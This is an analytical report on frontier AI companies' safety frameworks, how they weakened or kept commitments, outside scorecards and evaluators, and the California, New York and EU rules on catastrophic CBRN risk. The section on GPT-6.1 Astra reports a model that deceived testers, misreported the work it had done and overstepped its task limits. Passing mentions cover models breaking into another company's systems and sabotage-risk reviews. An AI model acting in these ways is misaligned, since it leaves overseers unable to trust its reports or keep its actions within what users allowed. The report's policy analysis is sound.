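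Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay matters little, but the missing techniques are more serious because without them the tests may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but outsiders could not verify this.

Anthropic then changed its rules as well as its behaviour. It extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had forced staff to rush, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could predict a model's abilities precisely enough to establish it. Both changes are defensible, but the company stopped missing these two requirements partly because it removed them.

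The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, but its duty to disclose such lapses has since weakened. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish information periodically about internal reports of possible non-compliance. In the February 2026 version, it promised quarterly updates to its board, but said only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. Its Risk Reports must still describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards it said it had, but they might not include a lapse like those of 2024, because a late test is not a failed safeguard.

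### Eight days before ASL-3

Anthropic kept the most important promise in its early policy, which was to treat a model as having crossed the weapons threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. It did this with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, but in the weeks before, it had reduced what the promise required.

On 31 March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the level below. The tests for ASL-4, for example, should have been ready when it developed its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

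On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers, including Anthropic's own employees, from stealing a model's weights. The previous version made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded "sophisticated" insiders in general, who are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defined them as people with standing access to the systems that process the weights, or with the right to request temporary access.

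Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it thought that a weapons disaster at this level of capability would involve many people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Second, it thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk significantly.

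The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible. The small number of employees is less reassuring, because a single thief could put the weights online. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve sensitive access would make that harder.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy, has since acknowledged that staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders. He considered that goal unrealistic in the time available. If Karnofsky is right, the amendment brought the written standard closer to what the company could do, just before the standard took effect.

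### The promise to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the industry. The table compares the old policy's rule for pausing training with the one that replaced it.

| | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and Anthropic does not yet have that security | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it either has a clear lead or faces only competitors with strong safeguards |
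| What Anthropic promises | To "pause training" | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| When it can continue | When it has the security in place and has established that it is sufficient | When it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or no longer has the lead, or when it matches its competitors' safeguards |
| A model that is dangerous only because it could help make weapons | Covered | Not covered |

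The old policy went further in an emergency, requiring Anthropic to withdraw any released model it could not protect adequately even with temporary measures, and to delete any weights it could not secure. Neither step was needed, because the company had ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in October 2024.

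Anthropic eventually removed the promise instead of using the exception. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, so the addition creates no obligation.

### Why Anthropic rewrote it

In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the old one with some success. The old policy had pushed the company to develop better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also said that three things had gone wrong.

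Anthropic had expected the thresholds to produce agreement about danger. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question. Anthropic could still apply safeguards as a precaution, but persuading governments and rivals to do the same was much harder.

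Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, which judged that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

This last example is less convincing than it seems, because Anthropic itself recommends that the industry meet roughly the fourth level, not the fifth, for a model that crosses the novel weapons threshold. That the fifth level is impossible does not mean Anthropic could not have reached the fourth, although doing so might have been slow and expensive enough to require a pause.

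Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. Outsiders can more easily criticise a promise that has been openly weakened than one that sounds strict but is loosely defined.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on how the old policy affected judgement inside the company. A finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. This created great pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, or that safeguards were nearly good enough. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure.

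Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would have prompted the world to act. With the evidence so ambiguous, others might have seen it as a false alarm, and some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. In his view, a policy works best when its goals are demanding but achievable, because staff then have a reason to work towards them.

The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to any promise that becomes burdensome when a company reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Removing the burden makes it easier for the company to publish an honest finding, but it also means the company has to do less in response.

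### Approval with reservations

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more positively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, though it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why.

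They also valued the Risk Reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic added. The Roadmap lists dated goals for security and other safeguards, which Anthropic describes as public targets, not firm commitments. The company did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, but Anthropic will draw less attention if it acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They were less troubled by this than other critics were because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

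They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting, and noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic. The exception had always made the promise conditional, but the company had let people believe it was binding. In their view, Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability. And if the basic problem is that no company can act alone, they argued, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

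By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals. It had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, since starting a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

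### A new threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its upper weapons threshold, now called CB-2, giving it a third definition in fourteen months. In its log, Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

From March 2025, a model crossed the equivalent threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists perform roughly as well as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. From February 2026, it had to give significant help to, for example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources, and the resulting weapon had to be able to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current wording, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

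The current wording therefore covers less harmful weapons than February's did, but a model must provide more help to cross the threshold. A model that could do a top specialist's job on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross it now but would not have in February. A model that greatly sped up an expert team's work on a far more harmful weapon, but could not replace a specialist, could have crossed it in February but would not now. The second kind of model seems likely to appear first, because models usually become useful assistants before they can replace an expert.

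Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after the change and judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It is unclear whether the company would have reached the same conclusion under the February wording.

The answer mattered less than it would have a year earlier, because the rewrite had already removed any duty to pause at this threshold and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the CB-2 protections anyway. The more lasting problem is that outsiders cannot easily follow the trend. If a company reports in spring and again in summer that its models are below a threshold, readers will assume the two findings mean the same thing, which in this case would be wrong.

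### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's rating?

OpenAI has rewritten its framework once, in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Under the new one, it can release a model that scores "high" if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

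The two rules have a similar purpose, and both rely on OpenAI's judgement. But the old one required OpenAI to give the protected model a score, which outsiders could compare with the limit. OpenAI replaced that rule three months before ChatGPT agent became its first model rated High in biology, so this promise too changed before it applied.

A more serious allegation is that OpenAI lowered its risk rating for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation. The company had rated the model High that August as a precaution. The summary does not give the new rating or the reason for the change.

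OpenAI's public documents do not show a reduction. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded in July 2026 that the GPT-5 system card page still described the precautionary approach to High capability. This is weak evidence against the Journal's account, because a system card describes a model at its release and may never be updated. Later documents are better evidence. They show that OpenAI also treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, as High in biology, and has continued to give its leading models that rating. It would be odd for OpenAI to give similar models this rating a few weeks after deciding that GPT-5 was not dangerous enough for it.

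Pearl and Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, report only general statements from OpenAI in response. These describe how the company prevents misuse but neither confirm nor deny that it changed the rating.

Several explanations fit the known facts. OpenAI may have kept an internal rating that differed from the public one. It may have reassessed only one version of GPT-5, since the August rating applied to the reasoning version. The Journal's sources may have been mistaken, or they may have been describing the risk that remained after safeguards, which can fall while the model's ability stays the same.

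Even if OpenAI did lower the rating, it did not necessarily break a promise. It had no definitive evidence when it gave the High rating, and new evidence, such as a laboratory trial in which the model helped beginners only a little, could justify removing it. The change would matter most if OpenAI had also relaxed the safeguards that a High rating requires, or had lowered the rating because it was inconvenient. OpenAI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the date of any change, the versions it affected, the evidence for it, and what happened to the safeguards.

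### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. Within days, anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until 16 April, and critics complained that the six-page document gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It had earlier said that it had not published a model card at the launch because the release was experimental.

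In 2023 Google agreed at the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and it later promised in Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information. Neither promise set a deadline, and Google did eventually publish, so it did not clearly break its word. But its explanation that the model was experimental is weak, because someone looking for dangerous help can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. If Google had promised to publish the test results on the day the public got access, publishing late would clearly have broken that promise.

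xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, did set itself a deadline and missed it. It was among the companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It released a draft that month, but the draft applied only to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. xAI promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late.

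On 9 July, xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a system card. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The public could not see the results of those tests for six weeks, until xAI published a model card on the same day as the framework.

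The critics worked for competitors, but the dates support their criticism. xAI's record then improved, and it published a model card when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had intended to use the new model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done.

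OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because of what it knew about weapons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and telling users what work it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models but overstepped its limits more.

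OpenAI said it sets a very high standard for its releases, and in this case it acted accordingly. It had not published a pass mark for this kind of conduct, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed. OpenAI also made the decision after a summer in which its models had broken into another company's systems, when releasing a less trustworthy model would have been unusually damaging. Withholding the model did OpenAI limited harm, since it released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later.

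The cancellation shows that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety, but it is a poor guide to what the company would do about biological risks. When a model could help someone build weapons, a developer can block certain questions or restrict who may ask them, and still sell the model's other abilities. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work may do so on any task, so filtering a single subject would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra fit to release.

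## Who checks the developers, and what do they find?

OpenAI's staff decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready. Outsiders who want to check such decisions have less information than staff do. Some grade a company's written safety framework, others check whether the company followed it, and a few try to judge how much risk remains once a model and its safeguards are in use.

A good grade for a company's framework doesn't mean that its models are safe. The company may ignore the framework, or follow it faithfully but have set its thresholds too high. A company that promises only to "consider" testing its models can keep that promise without testing any of them. A company with a poor framework may still add little risk if its models are not very capable.

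### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed grading of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

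Each company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weight the criteria by importance and count the four areas equally. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, the average of its 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

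One criterion is whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. The table shows how three companies did.

| Company | Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | Specific catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area of risk |
| xAI | 50% | A figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but nothing for loss of control |
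| Google DeepMind | 10% | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", without definitions |

A stricter criterion requires companies to state a probability as well as a severity, and no company scored above 10% on it. xAI's figure, for example, gives the size of the disaster but not whether the company would accept a one in a hundred chance of it or only one in a million. The companies did just as badly at setting measurable standards for their safeguards against misuse. None had committed to a numerical limit, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its safeguards succeed.

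Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 42.5% and 30%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would average 62.5%. Across all 65 criteria, this method gives 54%, three times the median.

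The 54% figure undercuts the excuse that better commitments are impossible, since some company has already written down each commitment it counts. It is weaker evidence that one company could keep them all. Companies outside the leading five developers had the best score on 16 of the criteria, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal without giving up much. The figure also shows how much is missing from every company's commitments. Governance had the highest ceiling, 75%, perhaps because companies can borrow practices from banks and power plants. The ceiling for analysing risk was only 39%, and the methods needed to raise it may not exist yet.

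Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The scorers settled most of their disagreements through discussion, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could easily have been reversed. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

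The method is better at detecting change within one company. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced a CBRN threshold that mentioned specific kinds of help, such as scientific protocols, with the vaguer "uplift in reference scenarios". It also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions. Both changes lowered its scores. The researchers acknowledge that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what the company publishes, but Google didn't explain them clearly enough for outsiders to tell.

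### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

OpenAI came second in that ranking, but Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judged the same framework much more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used a method from the study of design, which examines what an object lets people do, to sort the framework's provisions by strength, according to whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. They found provisions that request safety measures but none that demand them.

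They concluded that the framework requests tests in only three of 24 categories of AI risk, encourages OpenAI to release models it would once have rated "medium", and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if competitors do.

The clauses on who decides support the last conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot stop a release.

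The board, however, "may reverse a decision" or require a different one, according to a clause that Coggins and colleagues themselves quote. They discount this check partly because Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-led the board's safety committee, citing OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the committee. But OpenAI reorganised the committee that September under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Altman left it. The chief executive can therefore act first and be overruled later, though the board may find it hard to undo a release that it learns of late.

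The other arguments are weaker. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework requires nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Contracts and statutes can be PDF files too. Whether a document binds anyone depends on who can enforce it, not on its format.

Dropping the "medium" label allows the release of models in that class without extra conditions, but it doesn't encourage their release. The researchers themselves treat "allows" as weaker than "encourages". The clause about competitors also has conditions, which the researchers quote in an endnote but leave out of their headline finding.

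Their analysis gives no weight to OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored that promise at 50%, the joint highest score for a commitment to stop. The promise is firmly worded, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model is Critical.

The paper's title is literally correct, because OpenAI's leaders and board could between them waive every safeguard in the framework. But the same is true of almost any voluntary policy, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's is worse than its rivals'. It is also weak evidence of how the company will behave. OpenAI paused some work on Astra under the framework in August 2026, even though, on this reading, the framework didn't guarantee any safeguards.

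### Counting kept promises

Researchers can check compliance more directly when companies have all signed the same commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024, using what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

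A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, since companies have good reasons to keep some security measures quiet. Stealing the weights would defeat many of the safeguards against CBRN misuse, yet the public mostly has to trust the companies to keep them secure.

The simplest way to measure compliance with the commitments made in Seoul is to count published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list twelve signatories that had produced one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. That is a compliance rate of two-thirds. This measure is generous because it counts xAI, which missed its deadline, and gives Cohere's framework, which scored 8%, the same credit as Anthropic's.

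### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The experts decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

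It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for earlier editions.

The index has no separate grade for CBRN. The closest is its risk assessment grade, which also covers tests for hacking and other dangers. The table shows that grade, the overall grade, and the chemical and biological testing that the institute recorded for each company's leading model.

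| Company and model | Overall | Risk assessment | Chemical and biological testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | Virology questions, DNA screening evasion, biological design tasks, red-teaming by 11 experts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C | C+ | Virology and laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design, outside testing |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | C+ | Question sets, expert scenarios, outside testing, early results from a laboratory trial |
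| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | Scientific knowledge, laboratory debugging, agent tasks |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | F | D- | Knowledge and troubleshooting questions; no risk level assigned |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | D- | F | No details |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D- | F | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | F | None mentioned |
| Mistral, Large 3 | F | F | None mentioned |

The most reliable result is the wide gap between the top and bottom of the table. Three companies ran several kinds of biological test and described their methods, while four published nothing substantial. Meta falls in between. It judged Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower risk with them.

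Comparisons based on small differences in grades are less reliable. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in its tables but a C+ in one place in its text. OpenAI's apparent fall from a C+ in the previous edition may be equally small. The institute also added two indicators this time, on safety incidents and on military use, so a company's overall grade could change even if it handles weapons risks the same way as before.

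Some indicators reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute organised against building superintelligence. Both fall under information sharing, so they affect a company's overall grade but not its risk assessment grade.

The reviewers found that no company ran a human uplift trial on the model the index assessed, an omission one reviewer called "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run such a trial that spring, but on Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute had not chosen to assess. The institute's own evidence contradicts the finding, because it lists an outside laboratory trial for Google. Part of that evidence comes from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, which may explain the contradiction.

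A letter grade also hides unexplained results. The institute records that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below Google's early warning level for CBRN, even in Deep Think mode, although the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it. Google may have changed its tests or its warning level, or the newer model may really have done worse. Someone deciding how far to trust Google's assessments would want to know which of these happened, but can't learn that from a C+.

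The index also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and every company in the top three has since replaced the model it was graded on.

### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

A company can raise its score by adding a risk officer's job description, a list of threat scenarios and a promise of outside audits to its published documents, without changing how it builds models. A company that takes great care in private but publishes little may score lower.

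The rankings partly support this objection. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios in more detail and Google's is worded more loosely. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also placed Google well ahead, and one of its reviewers thought Meta's framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks in particular.

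Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate those that promise much and do not follow through. But they argue that a framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper or system card may describe something a company did only once. They also chose criteria for practices they think companies should document publicly. They think the legal liability that detailed promises may create is part of what makes a framework useful. They add that outsiders cannot tell a careful but secretive company from a careless one without independent audits.

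These scores are useful for judging what the public can hold a company to, but not for judging which company's models are least likely to contribute to an attack. A company with a low score has given outsiders little reason for confidence. Even a high score shows only that the company has made commitments definite enough for outsiders to object if it breaks them.

The Future of Life Institute tries to avoid the problem by including incidents, test results and journalists' findings. But it too must assume that official reports are true, and it did not grade how well companies protect their model weights because the companies disclose so little about it. More public evidence makes it easier to judge what companies do and not only what they write, but a full check requires someone with access to the companies' internal work.

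### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator with access to a model can test some of the developer's claims about it. With poor access, the evaluator may miss a dangerous ability that better tools would have revealed, or may raise an alarm about one that safeguards the evaluator hasn't seen would block.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outsiders can help when a company assesses what a model can do and when it assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can confirm the company's findings, bring independent methods and supply expertise that its staff lack. But the Forum recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when they are appropriate.

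External evaluators often have little time. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, enough to find a serious fault but not to run a trial with human participants, which takes months. Employees may also start using a model before the evaluators have finished. In its survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

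Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. All twelve scored zero. This does not show that any company has suppressed a report, and SecureBio has published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But readers who see only favourable reports cannot know whether others were withheld.

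The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside evaluators. Payment alone does not discredit a finding, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. It is more worrying when an evaluator depends on one developer for much of its income and needs that developer's permission to publish.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. If evaluators use it consistently, readers will be able to tell a real outside test from consultancy work that the developer controlled. But the standard is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for a less demanding evaluator.

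Publishing every detail of a CBRN test would be unwise. According to a post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators explain clearly what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive details that could help an attacker or leak into the training of later models. Readers can then judge the design of a test but not the answers, so they have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

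Anthropic has promised outside reviews that are closer to an audit. In its May 2025 policy, it committed to a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. In February 2026, it added external review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Outside experts would see a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. Such a review could assess the risk that remains after safeguards, which a scorecard or a check on procedure can't do.

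Anthropic said when it announced the change that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it had begun trial runs. One of the institute's reviewers, who saw evidence up to June, still described the company as having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR had published a review of an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, but that report covered the risk that a model would sabotage people's work. Reviewing the case on biological weapons would take different specialists, who would have to leave much of their evidence out of what they published.

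## What do governments require?

An outside evaluator can test a model only if its developer agrees. Governments can require disclosure by law, fine a company, or order it to withdraw a model. American state laws mainly require developers to write a safety framework and follow it, while the European Union also requires them to reduce the risks. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, although in June 2026 it used export controls in a way that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

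### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

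The law excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes those behind chatbots. This is a legal version of uplift, but a company can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, a comparison that some companies' frameworks allow.

A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Google took three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and a similar delay by a company covered by the law would probably be illegal now. The law exempts models shared mainly for evaluation, but a developer would have difficulty arguing that this exemption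 covers a model that anyone could use for free.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of the duties in California's law, but it gives companies less time than California does to report incidents and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle risks.

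Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in New York's financial regulator and help pay for the office. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence based on safety, but the office can make further rules.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
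| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duty on CBRN risk | Publish a framework and follow it | The same, in more detail | Assess and reduce the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No undue delay; within 10 days for a death under the Code of Practice |
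| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times higher. Only New York's attorney general can bring a case under the RAISE Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's attorney general enforces that state's law.

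Both laws also face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws. By then, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk.

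### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can fine providers and order them to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

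The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess CBRN risks, along with the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company defines levels of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It also sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

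Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

### When a company weakens its framework

Suppose a company commits in its framework to having its classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests in a certain biology test, but its next model blocks only 95%. Releasing that model would violate the framework, and California could fine the company up to $1 million. But the company could legally release the model if it first lowered its standard to 90%. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of the lower standard only after the release.

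If a law set the minimum at 99%, releasing the model would still be illegal even if the company rewrote its framework.

The EU's approach lies between these two. The company chooses its own standard under the Code, but the Commission can decide that 90% doesn't adequately reduce the risk and order the company to do more. The Act contains no figure, so the company could dispute the Commission's judgement.

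Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law doesn't require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks at all. That is a little too strong, because a company must provide any safeguard it promises in its framework. But the law sets no minimum for what the company must promise. The law's best effect may be to make it harder for companies to weaken their promises quietly.

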